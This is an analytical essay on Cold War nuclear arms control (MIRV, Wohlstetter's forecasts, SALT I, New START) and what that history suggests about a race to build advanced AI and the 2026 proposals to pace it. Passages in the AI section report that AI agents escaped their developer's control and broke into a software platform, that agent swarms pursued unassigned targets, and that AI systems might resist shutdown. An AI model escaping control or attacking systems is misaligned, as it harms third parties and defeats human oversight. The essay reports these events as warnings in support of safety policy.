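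But MIRV also had other origins. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told the Senate in 1968 that the idea originally came from a wish to cover more targets. Planners in the early 1960s had more targets than Minuteman missiles. McNamara liked MIRV because it helped him refuse the Air Force's requests for more missiles. Engineers already knew how to release several satellites from one rocket, and the same method could release several warheads.

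The United States carried on with the full MIRV programme after the 1972 treaty limited Soviet missile defences. If those defences had been the main reason for MIRV, the treaty should have removed most of the need for it. Fear of an ABM system helped to start the programme and justify its cost, but military demand and working technology were enough to keep it going.

### Wohlstetter's figures

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the idea of an action–reaction race in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). Supporters of the idea said that American officials invariably overestimated Soviet forces, built too much in response and so drove the Soviets to build more. Wohlstetter tested this by comparing 51 long-term forecasts that secretaries of defense had made between 1962 and 1971 with what the Soviet Union actually deployed.

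| Soviet force | Forecasts | Mid-range forecasts that were too high | Average mid-range forecast as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 11 | 0 | 67% |
| Submarine missiles | 15 | 1 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 77% |

Even the high end of the forecasts exceeded the actual number in only nine of 51 cases. The table understates the errors, because forecasters already knew about missiles in place or under construction. Wohlstetter calculated that new Soviet ICBM deployments beyond these known missiles averaged three times what officials had predicted.

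He thought they had overcorrected for the missile gap and had assumed that the Soviets shared their view of how many missiles were enough. In April 1965 McNamara said there was no sign that the Soviet Union wanted a strategic force as large as the American one. The Soviet Union had roughly 200 ICBMs then, and in the year to October 1967 its total rose from 340 to 720.

In a second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"* (Wohlstetter 1974), he argued that the United States was hardly racing. Adjusted for inflation, its annual budget for strategic forces had fallen from more than $19 billion in the peak years before 1962 to less than $7 billion in 1974. The explosive power of its strategic stockpile had peaked at two and a half times the 1972 level, and the area it could destroy had roughly halved since 1960.

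Wohlstetter also wrote that the action-reaction theory was a "portentous tautology" if "reaction" could mean building more, building less or doing nothing. A forecast of a large enemy force may discourage a response by making it look hopeless, and McNamara had cited the growing Soviet missile force as a reason not to build a heavy ABM system.

His figures refute the claim that Americans always overestimated, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that each side's arming influenced the other's. All 51 forecasts date from after the missile gap, so they leave out the largest overestimates and the weapons orders that followed. The eleven ICBM forecasts all concern one Soviet build-up, and officials who misjudged it once were likely to misjudge it again. He also tested forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers but not of Soviet defences. Americans did exaggerate those defences, and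 forecasts of them were the ones relevant to MIRV.

The falling budgets are also less reassuring than they look. The United States spent heavily around 1960 because it was buying a new force, and spent less once it had one. MIRV then added warheads cheaply. Wohlstetter acknowledged that the number of offensive warheads had risen by about half between 1958–1960 and 1972, and the MIRV programme still had years to run. He was right that a simple count treats a small warhead as equal to a huge one, but many small, accurate warheads are better than a few large ones for destroying silos.

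Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official who later negotiated with the Soviets for President Carter, replied in his *Foreign Policy* essay "Apes on a Treadmill" that buying unnecessary weapons as bargaining chips would only bring a comparable Soviet response. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, the exchange influenced American policy for decades. Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, observed that the Soviets built up both when the Americans did and when the Americans slowed down. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research group, goes further and finds no case in which the United States was the leading cause of an action–reaction race.

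Soviet behaviour fits a slow reaction better than it fits that conclusion. The number of American launchers stopped growing in 1967, but the Soviet build-up was a response to decisions Kennedy had made in 1961, and it continued for years because factories and missile designs were already committed. Reaction does not explain why the Soviets went well past the American number. By 1972 they had about 1,600 ICBM launchers, built or under construction, compared with 1,054 American ones. Ambition, the wish for a margin of safety and the interests of the Soviet missile industry are all plausible reasons.

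### Competition through arms control

Several recent historians accept that the two governments watched each other closely but doubt that misplaced fear was the main problem. Brendan Green's *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) argues that American leaders worried that the nuclear balance could still shift despite mutual vulnerability, and that they used arms control to steer the competition towards technologies in which the United States was strong.

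John Maurer's *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) describes Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, in similar terms, as wanting to stop the Soviets from adding launchers while the United States improved its own missiles. James Cameron's *The Double Game* (2018) gives Congress a larger role. Nixon privately disliked the rough equality he accepted in public, but after years of war in Vietnam, Congress would not pay for superiority. He had to trade away his ABM system before the Senate voted it down.

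This work shows how a government that wants an advantage can still sign an agreement if the limits fall mostly on what its rival does best. The evidence from the American side is strong because Nixon and Kissinger left many private records, including tapes. There is much less evidence of what Soviet leaders wanted. A leader may also seek an advantage out of fear that the balance will tip against him.

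### The agreements of May 1972

Johnson had hoped to open talks in 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed them. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in Helsinki in November 1969. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

| | ABM Treaty | Interim Agreement (SALT I) |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited, but either party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests | Five years |
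| Main limit | Two defended areas each, one around the capital and one around an ICBM field, with no more than 100 interceptors at each | No new fixed ICBM launchers, which left about 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet |
| Submarines | – | Up to 710 American launchers on 44 submarines and 950 Soviet launchers on 62, if each side retired older missiles to make room |
| Other restrictions | No nationwide defence, and no development or testing of ABMs based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land | No converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones |
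| Left out | Defences against aircraft | Bombers, MIRVs and missile accuracy |
| Checking | Each side's own satellites and other instruments | The same |

In 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one defended area each. The Soviets kept theirs around Moscow. The Americans finished theirs in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it down within months, after Congress voted to stop paying for it.

By limiting defences, each government accepted that the other could destroy it. Kosygin had rejected that reasoning five years earlier. The Soviets may have come to accept McNamara's argument, or they may have noticed that the Americans had better radars and computers and would probably win a race in defences. Either would explain why they were keener on an ABM treaty than on limits to their missiles.

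### Why limits were possible when control had failed

In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so any order of steps towards international control would have left one side exposed. By 1972 both the United States and the Soviet Union had a second-strike capability, and rough parity gave them similar things to trade. The Soviets had more launchers and bigger missiles, while the Americans had more warheads, more bombers and better accuracy.

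The earlier calculation about stages shows how much this mattered. To give up its bombs first in 1946, Washington would have needed a confidence of 0.7 that Moscow would comply, because a betrayal would have left it with nothing. A government that keeps more than a thousand missiles under the agreement loses much less from a betrayal. If *s*, the value it has left after a betrayal, rises from 0 to 6, the confidence it needs falls to (7 − 6)/(10 − 6), or 0.25.

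Satellites made it easier for each side to be confident that the other was complying. Silos took more than a year to build, submarines came out of a few known shipyards, and an ABM system needed huge radars, so either side would probably spot a serious violation before it mattered. The agreements called satellites and similar instruments "national technical means of verification". Each government promised not to interfere with the other's instruments or hide what those instruments were meant to detect.

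Verification by satellite largely avoided the trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting military secrets. Satellites already photographed both countries, so signing an agreement revealed little new. No foreign geologist or inspector had to enter the Soviet Union. Khrushchev had rejected aerial photography in 1955, but by 1972 his successors could not prevent photography from space and had satellites of their own.

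Ceilings were also easier to check than abolition, since fifty hidden missiles would have added less than 5 per cent to the Soviet ICBM force. But the agreements left both arsenals in place and did not restrict the factories that made fissile material, whose control the planners of 1946 had put first.

### What the limits left out

Satellite photographs showed the number of missile silos, but not how many warheads each missile carried. A ban on MIRV tests might have avoided this problem, because each side could monitor the other's test flights. The ban would have had to come before testing was complete, and the United States had begun its tests in 1968.

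In 1970 the two delegations exchanged proposals that resembled those of Baruch and Gromyko. The United States offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs but insisted on inspections, which it knew the Soviets would refuse. The Soviets offered to ban production and deployment but not testing. Such a ban would have let them catch up, and nobody could have verified it from outside. Neither government tried hard to find a compromise. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

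The next table shows how this affected American missiles. It includes only warheads that could be aimed separately, and its Poseidon figures are based on an assumed ten warheads per missile.

| American missiles | Launchers | Warheads before MIRV | Warheads after MIRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 1,054 | 1,054 | 2,154 |
| Submarine missiles | 656 | 656 | About 5,120 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | About 7,270 |

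The number of launchers did not change, but the number of warheads more than quadrupled. The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVs in 1974. According to Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), it was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its ICBM force, and some American intelligence projections put that force at 14,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. The larger Soviet missiles had seemed a tolerable concession when each carried one warhead, but they could carry more MIRVs than the American ones. By the late 1970s American strategists feared that the Soviets could destroy the Minuteman force in its silos, a danger the United States had helped to create by introducing MIRV first.

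Hopes in 1972 had been much higher. Wu's study of the Baruch plan came out that August with a foreword by Congressman Clement Zablocki, who wrote that there was hope "as never before" of an end to the competition. The agreements did prevent a race in defences, and they ended the rapid increase in Soviet ICBM launchers. It is harder to say how many warheads they prevented, because nobody knows how many each side would have thought necessary against a large ABM system.

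### Inspection for other countries

The United States and the Soviet Union found it easier to agree on keeping the bomb from everyone else. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 after a proposal by Eisenhower, promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects plants to check that nobody diverts their fissile material to weapons. It does not own the plants, and the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had rejected roughly this system of inspection without ownership as inadequate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since March 1970, made IAEA inspections compulsory for members without nuclear weapons, which also promised never to acquire any. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. Most countries have kept their side of the bargain, and far fewer have the bomb than many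 people in the 1960s expected. But the treaty restricted countries without nuclear weapons much more tightly than the nuclear powers. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that a conference to review the treaty ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so.

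### Arsenals and costs

The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, the year of McNamara's speech. It then shrank even as MIRV spread, because the military retired thousands of short-range and air-defence weapons. The Soviet stockpile peaked in 1986 at an estimated 40,000 or more, when the world total was about 70,000.

Stephen Schwartz and colleagues estimated in *Atomic Audit* (1998) that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, in 1996 dollars. About 7 per cent of this went on building the bombs, and more than half on the aircraft, missiles and submarines to deliver them. No comparable figure exists for the Soviet Union, though the burden on its smaller economy was certainly heavier.

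In January 2026 the world had about 12,187 warheads, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles and the rest were awaiting dismantlement. SIPRI's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026) gives totals of 5,420 for Russia, 5,042 for the United States and 620 for China. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. The number available for use was about 130 higher than a year earlier, though Kristensen and Korda attribute part of the rise to a new estimate of Russian forces.

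### The end of New START

After the Cold War, treaties cut the American and Russian arsenals and used inspectors as well as satellites to check compliance. New START, signed in 2010, was the last of them. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), it allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and did not resume after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without limits on their long-range nuclear forces for the first time in decades.

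There was no immediate rush to build. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Moscow said it got no answer (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*). In September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

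Both countries could put more warheads on their existing missiles, and without the treaty's data exchanges each will find it harder to know whether the other has done so. Missile defence is also in dispute again. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and now plans a missile shield called Golden Dome, which SIPRI says may cost $1.2 trillion. Kristensen and Korda write that perhaps the most important reason nuclear states are modernising their forces is to preserve a second strike against better enemy weapons and defences, which is close to what McNamara told Johnson in 1966.

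The problem is also no longer just one of parity between two countries. The Trump administration wants China in any new agreement. China has been reluctant because its arsenal is much smaller, but that arsenal is growing faster than any other. SIPRI thinks China could have at least as many ICBMs as Russia or the United States by about 2030. An equal limit for all three would either allow China a large build-up or require deep American and Russian cuts.

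On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. That morning, Trump said China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China stopped building, and that this would be hard for him. But the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi's statement before the meeting left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

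## How the episode is used in arguments about an AI race

Analysts have compared artificial intelligence with electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and dozens of other things. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed. People who want to race use it, and so do people who want to stop racing or put AI under international control, though they draw different lessons from the same few years. Most of them have in mind both artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as a capable human, and superintelligence, which would do it far better.

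### The case for racing

In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In February 2025 the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Both comparisons assume that a government willing to pay for a crash programme can get a decisive technology before its rivals do.

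The United States got the atomic bomb first, but Germany had given up a full bomb programme in 1942, so the Manhattan Project offers little evidence about how to win a close race. The American monopoly lasted only four years. The project was also meant to be secret. When a commission recommends a programme in a published report, Beijing can start to respond before the programme has produced anything.

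Others argue that a country has to be ahead before it can set rules. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, holds that the political systems in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules and norms for its use. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued more specifically in June 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it for safety. The country could spend the extra months on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) examines his argument at length.

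The United States had an atomic monopoly when it proposed the Baruch plan, but the plan still failed, which suggests that a lead is not enough to set the rules. A defender of the argument could reply that the atomic monopoly was weaker than it looked, and that a lead in superintelligence might be decisive. But the more decisive the lead, the more likely a rival is to try to stop it from growing. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed China would not attack first, that the United States could then intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable losses, and that Washington would still care about safety once it had won. They add that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home.

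The atomic lead is also a warning that it is hard to decide when to bargain with a lead without knowing how long it will last. Stimson and others wanted to give up part of it early in return for an agreement on international control, but officials who expected it to last until the 1960s saw no hurry.

### The case against racing

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in a race to superintelligence. The simplest is that the United States could lose, since at most one country can win.

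Another danger is war. A state that is falling behind might hand nuclear launch decisions to machines, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. AI is much harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they were stronger and expect to win a war. Some analysts fear that a superintelligence could find submarines at sea or build a leak-proof missile defence. James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts, but even an unfounded fear could make a government quick to fire in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would deliberately start a preventive war, because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if one side could see the other's systems rapidly improving themselves.

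Their third danger, losing control of the technology itself, has no real counterpart in the 1940s. Unlike a bomb, an AI system may pursue aims that its makers did not intend and resist being switched off. Building AGI is faster without worrying about safety, so the developers who worry least have an advantage in a race. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

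They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from it. The argument resembles Belfield's point that wartime scientists raced against a rival that had dropped out.

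This is a useful corrective, but the evidence does not fully support the conclusion. Rendall and colleagues say only that China is not obviously racing "in public". Stalin was not obviously racing in public in early 1946 either. Chinese companies are certainly competing. In September 2026 three American agencies, including the FBI, accused them of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from leading American models, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless. A company that copies a rival's products may want to win a race to superintelligence, but it could equally want to sell cheaper software. Rendall and colleagues make a stronger point when they warn that China might feel forced to race if Americans keep saying that it already is.

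### Control on the model of 1946

Some writers want to concentrate advanced AI research in an international monopoly, much as the Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch plans would have done with dangerous atomic work. Others prefer an agency that regulates national projects. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* proposes a United Nations process on verification and a body authorized to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. It recommends drawing on arms control experience to design checks that work between rivals who do not trust each other.

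These proposals are only partly right to assume that the 1946 design was sound and that the politics of the time defeated it. The consultants' reasoning about ownership was good, but it depended on uranium, large plants and a small civilian industry. Even under those conditions, both governments would have had to take risks that neither wanted. Rendall and colleagues expect the same obstacles to recur. They think joint research on AI safety might succeed where control fails, because whoever builds superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to align it.

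Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, finds traditional arms control poorly suited to AGI and suggests new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. The consultants of 1946 had also tried to separate dangerous activities from safe ones, and found that ordinary power stations did not fall wholly into either category. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether. They start from AI's potential to amplify a state's power, which is also why people want to control it.

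### Where the technologies differ

Zaidi and Dafoe chose the Baruch plan as a precedent because people recognised the bomb's power at once, did not know what it would lead to, and seriously debated how to govern it. They also listed the ways it is a poor guide to AI. Most of the differences make control harder, but several make it harder in some respects and easier in others.

States owned and paid for the early atomic programmes, while private companies build most AI. If two governments made a deal, each would have to restrain its own firms to keep it. But a government can regulate a company without giving up a weapon, and company employees can speak publicly. Rotblat was ordered not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he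 wrote publicly that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and that politicians of both parties responded.

Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful on one point, which is that an American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. But a missile kills within the hour, whereas a released model does its harm later, through whoever misuses it. *The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs* that Gibbons quotes, makes a broader version of this objection, that nuclear history has "no comparable analog to the public release" of a capability that anyone can use and improve. The objection is a reason not to copy treaties that bind only governments, but it does much less to refute lessons about how two rival governments interpret each other's behaviour.

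AI also has far more civilian uses than atomic energy had in 1946. The "red light" rule against national uranium mines was workable because hardly anyone needed one. No country could apply such a rule to every large data centre without crippling ordinary business. But wide use also means there is more to share, whereas Baruch could offer Moscow only a part in an industry that did not yet exist.

Verification is harder because AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test that rivals can detect from outside, and software is easier to hide than a missile silo. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, inspectors would therefore need deeper access, which would expose more secrets. Advanced computer chips are the best candidate for an equivalent of uranium, because a large share of the world's supply comes from Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues expect controlling chips to help only for a while, since better algorithms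 will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The attempt to corner the world's uranium suggests another drawback, since it gave Stalin evidence of American intentions. The United States now restricts chip sales to China, and China's Commerce Ministry accuses it of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

The most important difference between the two races may be that the value of more capable AI does not level off. Extra warheads lost much of their value once both sides could retaliate, which made the agreements of 1972 possible. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. If they are right, arming while the other side holds back remains a large advantage, and each government has a reason to race however confident it is in the other's restraint. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence,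 deterrence would limit what the winner of an AI race could do, at least against another nuclear power. The case for racing depends heavily on whether AI's strategic value has such limits, and nobody has settled that question.

Before governments began to negotiate, Hiroshima had shown the world what an atomic bomb could do. AI has had no such demonstration, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that its accident risks are subtler and can sound fantastic. This makes it harder to win support for control. But Hiroshima also set off Stalin's crash programme, so a dramatic demonstration of power can speed up a race as well as frighten people out of one. A dramatic failure might do more to build support for control. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share software. Coxon thought such "warning shots" had made agreements between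 American companies more viable.

Zaidi and Dafoe also expect AI accidents to be harder to prevent than nuclear ones, because AI systems adapt. This could favour agreement if leaders believed it. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, arming alone was worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. Suppose any racing carries a chance *r* of a disaster worth 0 to everyone. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − *r*), which falls below 3 once *r* passes 25 per cent. The game then becomes a stag hunt, and reassurance can work again. If leaders think a disaster much worse than losing and value it at −5, the threshold drops to about 11 per cent, but a leader who puts the risk at 2 per cent still faces a prisoner's dilemma.

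Two of the differences they draw between the nuclear race and an AI race favour international control. They judged in 2021 that today's great powers have less sharply opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and know each other better. The claim that they know each other better still looks sound, but the claim about their interests is harder to believe now than it was in 2021.

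### A model of racing and safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model the trade-off between speed and safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

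A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, as in the slogan "Better dead than Red".

Take two teams with full enmity that know each other's capabilities. Team A has 0.8 and Team B has 0.5.

1. Suppose A chooses a safety level of 0.6. Its score is 0.2.
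2. B can beat that by choosing a safety level just under 0.3. This gives B almost a 30 per cent chance of a safe AI of its own, which it prefers to the nothing it gets if A wins.
3. A foresees this and cuts its own safety. It has to go on cutting until B could not win even by abandoning safety altogether, which happens when A's level reaches 0.3.
4. A wins, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

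If enmity were 0.5, A could stop at a safety level of 0.6. B would have no reason to undercut A, because it would get 0.3 from doing so and the same 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from letting A win. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A known lead therefore allows more safety, as Aschenbrenner argued, but greater enmity reduces this benefit.

Information has a less obvious effect. Suppose neither team knows any capability, not even its own. Cutting safety then helps a team win only if the two are close in capability, and it adds needless risk whenever the team would have won anyway. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of μ/(2*e*), again up to 1, where a larger μ means that skill matters more relative to risk-taking. The table shows the average chance of disaster with full enmity.

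| What the teams know | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Two teams that learn they are nearly level will cut safety almost to nothing. Learning that one team is far ahead raises safety, but safety cannot rise above 1, and on average the information does more harm than good. Adding teams usually increases the danger too. With μ at 2 and no information, two teams both choose full safety, while five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4. A single team has no competitors and can be as careful as it likes, which is the strongest theoretical argument for an international monopoly.

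The result about information depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relaxed this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), where a small lead may raise a team's chance of winning only slightly. They found that teams take more risks when they learn they are close and fewer when they learn they are far apart. The increase in risk tends to outweigh the decrease when a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

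By this reasoning, Americans should have been able to relax when the missile gap ended and they learned that they were well ahead. But the Minuteman orders stayed large, partly because of domestic politics, which neither model includes. Both models also leave out spying, sabotage and war, and treat each country as one team. They are more useful for explaining why a close and hostile race is dangerous than for predicting how dangerous a particular race will be.

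### The slowdown proposal of September 2026

By the summer of 2026 some people inside leading AI companies wanted outside help to slow down. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, more than 1,300 of their employees asked the American government in July to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a public proposal.

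Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for pacing AI development. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and in the Hugging Face attack a swarm of agents had gone after targets nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted to give safety work time to keep up without halting training.

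His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
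3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step fits the view of the consultants of 1946, who thought inspectors were useless unless they knew as much as the people they were inspecting. It is also the easiest step, because a company can admit an evaluator from its own country without exposing anything to a foreign power.

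OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators as well. He also postponed OpenAI's share offering until 2027, citing safety. *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, in The Business Times, reported that Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. The newspaper noted that competition regulators might not let rivals slow down together, and that critics have sometimes dismissed such warnings as marketing. The suspicion is fair, but marketing does not explain why OpenAI would delay its share offering.

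Amodei wrote that the third step, pacing the whole world, would require cooperation with China, but that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". He wanted to keep the restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment and add measures against the theft and copying of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. This resembles the Baruch plan's order of steps, because in both the United States would keep its advantage during the early stages and its rival would have to trust it about the later ones.

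Anthropic had already said that a real pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called this an extremely complex form of arms control and expressed doubt that there was time for it.

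### The responses of Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the idea two days later. He called the push for government action to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, and wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The same day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* had called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* credits that phrase to Xi Jinping, but KPBS traces it to an editorial.

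Alberto thinks the dispute looks a lot like Oppenheimer against Truman. In both cases scientists warned and a president declined to listen, but Truman's government proposed a plan for control to the United Nations, however flawed. Trump has offered Beijing nothing comparable. The Chinese objection more closely resembles the Soviet one. *Pravda* complained in 1946 that the United States would keep making bombs through most of the process, and the *Global Times* saw the restrictions on China as the real purpose of Amodei's plan.

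Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. At the White House he said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to the term. The official Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses only "AI" and does not mention an agreement on the term.

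The channel resembles the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow more than the Baruch plan, because it requires neither country to build less. When the summit ended, Trump told reporters that the "United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said he did not want to "open it up". In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a leader with a comfortable and well-known margin can give up some of it for safety, but Trump treated the American lead as a reason not to.

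At home, Trump accepted a milder measure. On 29 September he and six technology executives, including Amodei, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that it is not legally enforceable. The accord covers how companies check their systems but does not limit how fast they improve them. At the same event, Trump said there would be a winner and a loser and "probably" no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

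Amodei (2026) returned to the subject at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, after outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He welcomed the incident channel and proposed American legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still thought a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he still wanted to keep controls on chip exports. An American law could slow American companies without waiting for Beijing, but it would also reduce the lead he wants to protect.
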